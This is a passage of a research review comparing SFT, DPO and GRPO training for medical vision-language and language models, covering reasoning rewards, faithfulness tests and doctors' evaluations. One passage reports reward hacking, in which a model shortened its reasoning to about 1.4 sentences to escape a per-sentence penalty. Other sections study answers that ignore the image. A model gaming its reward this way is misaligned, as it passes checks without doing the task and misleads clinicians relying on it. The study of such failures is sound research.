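|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 75.2% | 44.0% | 59% | 56.7 |
| GRPO, answer reward only | 80.5% | 41.5% | 52% | 65.6 |
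| GRPO, reasoning reward only | 77.8% | 47.0% | 60% | 60.0 |
| GRPO, both rewards | 82.8% | 48.7% | 59% | 61.3 |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 600 questions. If that is the size, GRPO with only the answer reward produced 32 more right answers than SFT, but 15 fewer right answers with fully correct reasoning. A change of 15 could be chance. The share of right answers with fully correct reasoning also fell, from 59 to 52 per cent, which is harder to dismiss as chance and is what one would expect from a reward based only on the answer. Adding the reasoning reward brought the share back to the SFT model's level but not above it. GPT-4o still rated the reasoning at least partly wrong for about two in five right answers.

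The evidence for "overthinking" is weaker. The answer reward alone made the reasoning 16 per cent longer than after SFT, and both rewards together made it 8 per cent longer. Med-R1's reasoning became shorter under a similar reward, so rewarding answers doesn't always lengthen the reasoning.

GPT-4o both wrote the reference reasoning and graded the results, and no clinician read either. Its grades measure agreement with a text based on the radiologist's report, so they are indirect evidence that the reasoning is medically correct and matches the image. Liang and colleagues did not test faithfulness, but they did count how often the answer appeared in the reasoning, a crude check of whether the reasoning supports the answer. This rose from 43.7 per cent after SFT to 50.2 per cent with both rewards.

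CheXPO-v2 reached 86.0 per cent accuracy after GRPO training on 5,000 questions, compared with 62.0 per cent for the 34-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-Vision. The comparison is uneven because CheXPO-v2 had trained on questions from the same datasets as the test questions, and the scores by question type suggest that HuatuoGPT-Vision was tested on a larger set. The study also has no model that received further SFT on the hard questions, so the gain over SFT may partly reflect the choice of questions.

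### Matching the reasoning sentence by sentence

Gulluk and Gevaert compare the model's reasoning with a reference without extracting any relations. Their reward takes three steps:

1. A general-purpose language model turns each sentence of both texts, including the final answer, into a vector.
2. An algorithm called dynamic time warping pairs the sentences in order. One sentence can be paired with several neighbouring ones, so the texts may differ in length. The algorithm chooses the pairing with the smallest total distance.
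3. The total is divided by the number of reference sentences to give $d$, and the reward is $e^{-d}$, which is 1 for identical texts.

Take the question of whether a heart is normal in size. The reference has three sentences: a normal heart takes up less than half the chest's width, this one takes up more, and so the answer is no. The model writes only two: the heart takes up more than half the chest's width, and the answer is no. Suppose these are the distances between the vectors:

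| | Normal heart is under half | This heart is over half | Answer: no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: over half | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Model: no | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The best pairing matches the model's first sentence with the first two reference sentences and its answer with the reference answer. The total is $0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.1$, so $d \approx 0.37$ and the reward is about 0.69.

Adding this reward to the rewards for format and an exact answer raised mean accuracy by three points. The gain was 4.6 points on both PathVQA and SLAKE, but only 1.1 on VQA-RAD, which is about the size of the reported uncertainty. A sequence-alignment method borrowed from DNA comparison did slightly worse.

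Because the final answer is part of both sequences, the new reward also gives partial credit for an answer close in meaning to the correct one. Some of the gain may come from this partial credit, and a control that rewarded only answer similarity would have shown how much.

The reference reasoning came from two VLMs, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2-VL-7B, which proposed one step at a time. DeepSeek-R1 discarded steps it judged wrong, and the search stopped when a chain reached the known answer. Because DeepSeek-R1 reads only text, it couldn't check whether a step matched the image. In one published example, the question is whether a microscope image shows liver tissue. The reference reasoning states that liver cells would be evidence but doesn't report any. It then treats signs of inflammation as a strong indicator and concludes yes. The reward would train a model to imitate this reasoning.

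Gulluk and Gevaert report scores only for the final answers. They show that matching the reference reasoning improves accuracy, but they don't measure any of the four properties of an explanation.

### Penalising the first wrong step

In *Breaking Failure Cascades*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), a team led from Korea University, tried to correct reasoning at the point where it goes wrong. They had GPT-5-mini mark each sentence of the reasoning on open-ended medical questions as valid or invalid. A sentence was valid if it agreed with reference reasoning from MedThink, a collection of written rationales, or if it helped to reach the correct answer. The label combines medical correctness and the match with the image, both judged through the reference, with support for the correct answer. It does not measure whether a sentence supports the answer the model actually gave, or whether the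 reasoning is faithful.

Answers were wrong more often when the first invalid sentence came early. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a cascade in which one early error causes later ones. That is plausible, but the correlation doesn't prove it. Part of the correlation follows from defining a valid sentence as one that helps to reach the right answer, because reasoning that leads towards a wrong answer from the start will contain few such sentences.

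Their method, MRPO, changes GRPO only when the final answer is wrong. In that case, valid sentences get a positive advantage and invalid ones get a penalty, which is larger for earlier sentences. If the response's advantage has a magnitude of 1, an invalid first sentence gets −2.72, one halfway through gets −1.65 and an invalid last sentence gets −1. In the effusion example, if the model correctly observed that the angle is blunted but then answered "no", the observation would still get a positive advantage.

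MRPO would do much less about the invented enlarged heart, because it leaves the advantages unchanged when the answer is right. The reward still includes an average score for valid sentences, but that score applies to the whole response. When Jung and colleagues corrected sentences in all responses, average accuracy was 1.2 to 1.8 points lower than with MRPO on the two models they tested. Tolerating flawed explanations of right answers therefore seems to have helped accuracy.

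| Share of failing chains that first fail early, by judge | Starting models | GRPO | MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 58.6% | 21.6% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.3% | 24.1% | 19.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 54.8% | 23.3% | 16.7% |

"Early" means within the first 40 per cent of the chain. The early, middle and late shares sum to 100 per cent for each method, so the table shows where failing chains first went wrong, not how many failed. A model could lower its early share by opening with safe statements, such as the type of scan. MRPO's lead over GRPO was largest when the judge was GPT-5-mini, which had also supplied the training reward, but MRPO also led under the other two judges.

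Most of the change had already occurred with ordinary GRPO, which used the same reward for valid sentences. The experiment didn't include a version of GRPO that rewarded only answers, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding the reasoning.

Accuracy changed less. Averaged over eight benchmarks, MRPO beat GRPO by 0.4 to 1.1 points on four models, with one training run each. GRPO scored 1.9 to 2.9 points higher than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that used the reference reasoning as training data, although SFT trained only a small set of added weights.

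A simpler penalty, which deducted a fixed amount for each invalid sentence wherever it appeared, led to reward hacking. One model shortened its reasoning to an average of 1.4 sentences, which left fewer sentences to penalise. To check GPT-5-mini's marking, one medical student judged 355 sentences and agreed with GPT-5-mini at a kappa of 0.71.

### Longer reasoning and attention to the image

Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) interrupted general-purpose reasoning models at various points and asked for an immediate answer. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than two points below its peak.

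GPT-5 classified 55 per cent of one model's errors as misreadings of the image and 33 per cent as faults of logic. In more than half of the misreadings, or about 32 per cent of all errors, the model would have answered correctly if stopped earlier. This somewhat overstates the harm from continued reasoning, because it includes every misreading where the model answered correctly at any of several stopping points, even by luck.

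The share of the model's attention on the image also fell as the text grew. Attention is only a rough guide to what determines an answer, so Tian and colleagues tested the explanation by showing the image again at intervals during the reasoning, which raised accuracy by about 1.5 points. The experiment concerns how much the model uses the image, not whether a given written explanation matches the image, and none of the benchmarks was medical.

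In medical VQA, *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning is often less accurate than a direct answer, across general, medical and closed models. Med-R1 also scored slightly higher on average without written reasoning. Liang and colleagues found the opposite after SFT. A model trained on reasoning scored 75.2 per cent, while one trained on short answers scored 70.0 per cent. One likely reason is that their reasoning texts drew on radiologists' reports, which contain information about the image that a short answer leaves out. The texts were also brief, so there was less time for attention to drift.

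### Changing the image and watching the answer

If a model gives the same answer whatever image it receives, an explanation that cites findings in the image can't be faithful. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) used this idea in *Beyond Accuracy* to test Huang and colleagues' MedVLThinker models before and after GRPO. They asked the models 400 questions from four medical benchmarks, once with the right image and once with a random image from the same benchmark. They also used word patterns to detect statements about what the image shows.

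| | Starting model | GRPO on text-only questions | GRPO on image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the right image | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Answers that changed with the image | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Unchanged answers among responses that described the image | 54.5% | 53.4% | 60.9% |

After GRPO on image questions, the model's accuracy was slightly higher, but its answers depended less on the image. This was clearest on PMC-VQA, the dataset used for that training, where accuracy rose from 50 to 57 per cent with the right image and from 25 to 44 per cent with the wrong one. Much of what the model learned evidently did not require the right image.

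The right answer to a yes-or-no question often stays the same when the image changes, since two patients can both have a normal liver. Zafar and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that 60 per cent of this model's answers ignore the image entirely. Comparing the model before and after training is more informative because the questions are the same, though the measures still conflict. On VQA-RAD, answers changed less often after GRPO (29 per cent, against 43 before), but the wrong image lowered accuracy more (by 17 points, against 9 before).

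General-purpose models show similar patterns. In *Thinking with Deltas* (2026), removing the images lowered a GRPO-trained model's accuracy only from 62.0 to 58.3 per cent. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) reports that models can improve on visual benchmarks after reinforcement learning without images. Long training with real images can also weaken a model's ability to locate and read details, even though its benchmark scores do not fall. The paper proposes training on tasks that can't be solved without visual evidence. On such a task, a model trained without images barely improved.

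The closest medical evidence on DPO is Gurram's experiment, in which neither DPO nor GRPO made a small model better at telling erased lesions from intact ones. The experiment tested only the model's answers, not its explanations.

Swapping the whole image also can't show which part of it mattered. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a more precise test, in which software edits only the region that experts marked as showing a finding. The benchmark keeps the cases where this edit changes the model's answer. In those cases, researchers know that the region influenced the answer and can check whether an explanation points to it.

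### Changing the reasoning and watching the answer

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested faithfulness more directly by editing a medical VLM's reasoning. A language model changed one clinical detail, such as the side, size or presence of a finding, and recorded the answer that the new text implied. The VLM then continued from the edited text as if the text were its own. For example, if the edit removed an effusion, a model that relied on its reasoning should switch from "yes" to "no" when asked whether there was one.

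LLaVA-Med gave the answer implied by the edited text in 73.5 per cent of cases, and MedGemma did so in 61.6 per cent. When the same text appeared in the prompt as outside evidence, the rates fell to 33.3 and 55.9 per cent, so the result depends heavily on how the test presents the edit. Both models' answers followed the edit least often when it swapped left and right, so doctors have particular reason to check the side in the answer itself.

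These results show that the written reasoning usually influences the answer, but not that it matches the image. A model scores well on the test if it follows a false statement that the image contradicts. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* treats the same behaviour as a weakness, because inserting wrong reasoning made general-purpose models trained with reinforcement learning much less robust. A trustworthy model would rely on its reasoning but correct it when it conflicts with the image, so an edit test needs to be combined with a check against the image. Bhowal and colleagues tested each model only as released, so their results don't show whether GRPO or DPO would make its reasoning more faithful.

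## Doctors compare SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same patient records

In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) trained one language model with SFT, DPO and GRPO on records from a single hospital, then had specialists judge some of the answers from the SFT and GRPO versions. This is a different team from those behind RRG-DPO and UniRG-CXR. The model handles only text, so the results can't show whether any training method improves how a model interprets images. The comparison is still useful for VLMs because the training methods are the same, and none of the image studies combined all three with a blinded review by specialists.

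### Five decisions and the reasoning behind them

The data are 8,201 records from an infertility clinic in Chengdu, China. Each record includes the patient's age, hormone levels, ultrasound findings and medical history. An 8-billion-parameter medical language model has to use this information to write its reasoning and make five decisions: the type of infertility, the initial diagnosis, the treatment (one of 11 kinds of assisted reproduction), the drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries (one of 12) and the starting dose.

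The clinic's doctors had recorded their decisions but not step-by-step reasoning. Liu and colleagues therefore had a language model write the reasoning, guided by six examples that physicians had prepared. SFT taught the model to reproduce both the reasoning and the decisions.

DPO and GRPO then continued from the SFT model on a set of 1,678 cases, most of them from categories that it confused or cases where it had made a mistake. For DPO, the preferred answer was the one based on the record and the rejected answer was the SFT model's own, so no doctor chose between answers. The GRPO reward was

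$$R = 0.2\,R_{\text{type}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{treatment}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{regimen}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{dose}}.$$

A dose within 25 units of the recorded one earns full credit, and a dose within 50 earns half. An answer with the right type and treatment, the wrong regimen and a dose 40 units off gets $0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6$. Neither the reasoning nor the initial diagnosis affects the score.

For in-context learning, the team added treatment guidelines to the SFT model's prompt instead of training it further. They told the model to use the guidelines only when it was unsure.

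### A lead of eleven decisions

| | SFT | In-context learning | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility | 92.57% | 90.83% | 92.20% | 92.57% |
| Treatment | 73.81% | 74.76% | 75.03% | 76.49% |
| Drug regimen | 63.70% | 59.44% | 60.90% | 62.36% |
| Average of these three | 76.69% | 75.01% | 76.04% | 77.14% |
| At least one correct diagnosis | 87.45% | 87.21% | 41.29% | 89.40% |
| Average error in dose (units) | 43.88 | 48.38 | 45.12 | 44.94 |

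GRPO has the highest average, but its lead over SFT is tiny. The percentages fit a test set of 821 records, which would mean GRPO made 1,900 correct decisions out of 2,463 and SFT 1,889. Of the four decisions in the reward, GRPO beat SFT only on the choice of treatment. It tied on the type of infertility and did slightly worse on the regimen and the dose. Liu and colleagues did not test these differences for significance. They also ran the SFT model on both training and test records when assembling the smaller set, and don't say whether they kept the test records out of the later training.

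Going by the published figures, most of GRPO's extra correct answers came from standard IVF, the most common treatment, although Liu and colleagues stress its gains on rare ones. GRPO identified about 25 more of the 483 standard IVF cases than SFT did, but it missed nine more of the 96 cases that called for ICSI, in which an embryologist injects a single sperm into the egg.

DPO more than halved the share of answers with a correct diagnosis. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length of the answers, because text shared by the preferred and rejected answers dilutes the preference signal. The choice of rejected answers may matter as much. The SFT model usually named at least one correct diagnosis, so many of the rejected answers probably did too. DPO could have made those diagnoses less probable wherever their wording differed from the record's. In at least 300 pairs, the rejected answer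 also had the right treatment and regimen.

### What the doctors preferred

A panel of reproductive specialists reviewed 100 cases without knowing the source of each answer. They scored the SFT and GRPO answers from 1 to 5, then chose the best among those two answers and the original physician's plan. Liu and colleagues don't report how many doctors took part or how often they agreed.

| | SFT | GRPO |
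|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of diagnosis | 4.04 | 3.99 |
| Reasoning | 4.17 | 4.08 |
| Feasibility of treatment | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| Hallucination rate | 18.6% | 15.0% |
| Chosen as the best answer | 51.2% | 26.2% |

The doctors preferred the original plan in the remaining 22.7 per cent. It is unclear whether that plan came with any reasoning. If it didn't, the doctors may have preferred answers that included an explanation, so the result doesn't establish that the models make better decisions than physicians.

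The abstract gives p-values of 0.035 for clearer reasoning and 0.019 for feasibility, while the main text gives 0.033 and 0.015. The difference affects whether the results are statistically significant after the team's correction for testing three scores. The correction raises the main text's values to 0.048 and 0.045, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it would raise both of the abstract's values to about 0.053.

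The win rates are stronger evidence. Even with only 100 independent votes, a split of 51 to 26 between SFT and GRPO would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The small sample is therefore a good reason to doubt the size of this panel's preference, but less so its existence. It is unknown whether doctors elsewhere would share it.

### Unrewarded reasoning or familiar style

Liu and colleagues call the result an "alignment paradox". They argue that because the reward gave no credit for sound reasoning, GRPO's reasoning could get worse while its decisions improved. This fits the lower reasoning score, but it explains the feasibility score less well, because the reward did cover the treatment, regimen and dose. The result may also be less paradoxical than the name suggests, since GRPO's regimens and doses matched the records slightly less well than SFT's.

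A reward that ignores the content of a model's reasoning doesn't always make the reasoning worse. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to list the diseases mentioned in radiology reports. They ran SFT on the labels alone, then GRPO with a reward for correct labels and for including reasoning in the required format. Two radiologists compared the SFT and GRPO versions' reasoning on 50 reports. One preferred GRPO in 30 cases and SFT in 17, and the other preferred GRPO in 18 and SFT in 11. The rest were ties. Neither margin is conclusive on its own, but both favor GRPO, the opposite of the infertility result.

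The likely reason is that the two SFT models had learned different things. Wei and colleagues' SFT examples contained no reasoning, and one of their three models stopped explaining its answers after SFT. GRPO partly restored the reasoning ability that SFT had damaged. A second round of SFT, on 200 reports with written reasoning, improved the models' reasoning more than GRPO did, by automatic measures. The infertility model had already learned from thousands of written explanations, so GRPO had less reasoning ability to restore and more that it could damage.

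Doctors at the hospital had also helped shape the style of those explanations. A companion study by Liu, Long and colleagues, *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, compared three ways of prompting a language model to write them. Two reproductive physicians from one centre rated 200 cases and gave the highest scores to the version guided by six carefully chosen examples. It averaged 4.56 for logic and clarity, compared with 4.18 for a version without examples. GPT-4o, using the same criteria, gave every version almost exactly 4.

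The SFT model therefore imitated a style that local specialists were already known to like, and GRPO training did not reward keeping it. Familiarity with that style could explain why the doctors preferred the SFT model's reasoning even though they found its diagnoses no more accurate and its hallucinations, if anything, more common. Radiologists in the CXRMate-2 study likewise favoured generated reports for readability but not for completeness. However, the preferred explanations in the companion study also scored higher for clinical accuracy (4.18 against 3.85), so the doctors were probably responding to more than style. Rewriting both models' answers in one style before the review would help separate the effects of style and content.

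The training data may also explain why the doctors disliked the GRPO model's output. GRPO training used mainly difficult cases, and no SFT model received further training on the same set. Without that comparison, the effect of GRPO can't be separated from the effect of training on difficult cases.

### DPO with short answers

DPO did much better in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, a 2025 comparison by Savage, Ma and colleagues in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. They trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using SFT and then DPO. They tested clinical reasoning with medical exam questions that had the answer options removed. Accuracy rose from 28 per cent after SFT to 36 per cent after DPO for one model, and from 33 to 40 per cent for the other.

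At least two physicians marked each answer and agreed 97 per cent of the time. Such high agreement was possible because they only had to decide whether a short answer matched the answer key. They didn't judge explanations, so "clinical reasoning" here means choosing the right diagnosis or treatment.

The preference pairs suited this test unusually well. The preferred answer was the correct exam option, and the rejected answer was a randomly chosen wrong option. A pair might contrast "pulmonary embolism" with "pneumonia", without a long explanation of either. In the infertility pairs, by contrast, the rejected answer was a long text that could be mostly right.

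The benefit also depended on the task. DPO raised the F1 score for deciding whether a doctor or a medical assistant should answer a patient's message from 0.58 to 0.74 on one model. It gave no benefit on a simple classification task, where SFT had already reached 0.97 to 0.98. Savage and colleagues suggest that negative examples help models to recognise more complex patterns, but they didn't test this explanation. They also didn't continue SFT for as long as the DPO models trained, although they chose training lengths based on when validation error levelled off. DPO took about two to four times as much computation as SFT.

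### A reward for the whole consultation

GRPO can also produce answers that doctors clearly prefer. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 simulated cases. The model questions a patient played by another language model, then submits a diagnosis, a management plan and clinical notes. Some simulated patients hide important facts or play down dangerous symptoms.

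A language-model judge with access to the true case scores each consultation on 26 scales, grouped into six qualities. With every quality rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the main part of the reward is

$$3\left(\tfrac{3}{9}\,\text{management} + \tfrac{2}{9}\,\text{diagnosis} + \tfrac{1}{9}\,(\text{history} + \text{communication} + \text{notes} + \text{style})\right).$$

Safety penalties are then subtracted from this total. Inventing part of the patient's history loses 2 points, while raising the diagnosis score from the worst possible to the best adds 0.67. In the infertility study, an invented fact in the reasoning was penalized only if it led to a wrong decision.

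Physicians compared the trained model with the original on 97 cases without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model overall in 87.6 per cent of cases and the original in 10.3 per cent. They preferred the trained model most often for gathering information (90.7 per cent of cases), and less often for the management plan (75.3 per cent) and the diagnosis (66.0 per cent). In most cases, they rated the two models equal on hallucinations.

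The automatic judge favoured the trained model even more than the doctors did. On a separate set of case-specific criteria, the trained model typically scored 0.61 points higher on a five-point scale in cases where physicians preferred it, and still 0.31 points higher where they did not. Liévin and colleagues attribute this bias to training against similar automatic scores. The physicians' preference shows that the gain wasn't only an artefact of the judge.

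### Why the results differ

| Study | What training rewarded | Starting point for comparison | What doctors judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility records | Four decisions | SFT with written reasoning | Reasoning, feasibility and best answer | SFT ahead of GRPO |
| Wei and colleagues | Disease labels and format | SFT on labels only | Reasoning | GRPO ahead of SFT |
| Savage and colleagues | Correct over incorrect short answers | SFT on correct answers | Correctness | DPO ahead of SFT |
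| Liévin and colleagues | Six qualities of a consultation | Original Gemini model | Consultation and plan | GRPO ahead of original |

In the JMIR study and ResidencyRL, training targeted much the same qualities that the doctors later judged. In the infertility study, the doctors scored reasoning, which the reward did not cover. This mismatch doesn't fully explain the results, because in the study by Wei and colleagues, GRPO outperformed the SFT model without any reward for the quality of reasoning. That SFT model had never learned to explain its answers for the task.

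The tasks also differed in whether the model could do better by asking more questions. An infertility record already contains the information the model needs. ResidencyRL's model could get more information by asking, and its consultations grew from a median of about 18 turns to 23 during training. ResidencyRL also started from a far more capable model and trained on many more cases, so the difference in rewards can't explain the results by itself.

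Liévin and colleagues had no SFT control, so the 87.6 per cent can't be compared directly with the infertility doctors' preference for SFT. Their closest substitute was to put five of the best consultations from GRPO training into the original model's prompt. This raised the model's automatic score for completeness of the history from 0.401 to 0.521, while GRPO reached 0.622. The management score rose from 0.825 to 0.843 with the examples and to 0.927 with GRPO. Examples alone therefore achieved about half of GRPO's gain in history-taking but less than a fifth of its gain in management. SFT on thousands of those consultations might have closed more of the gap.
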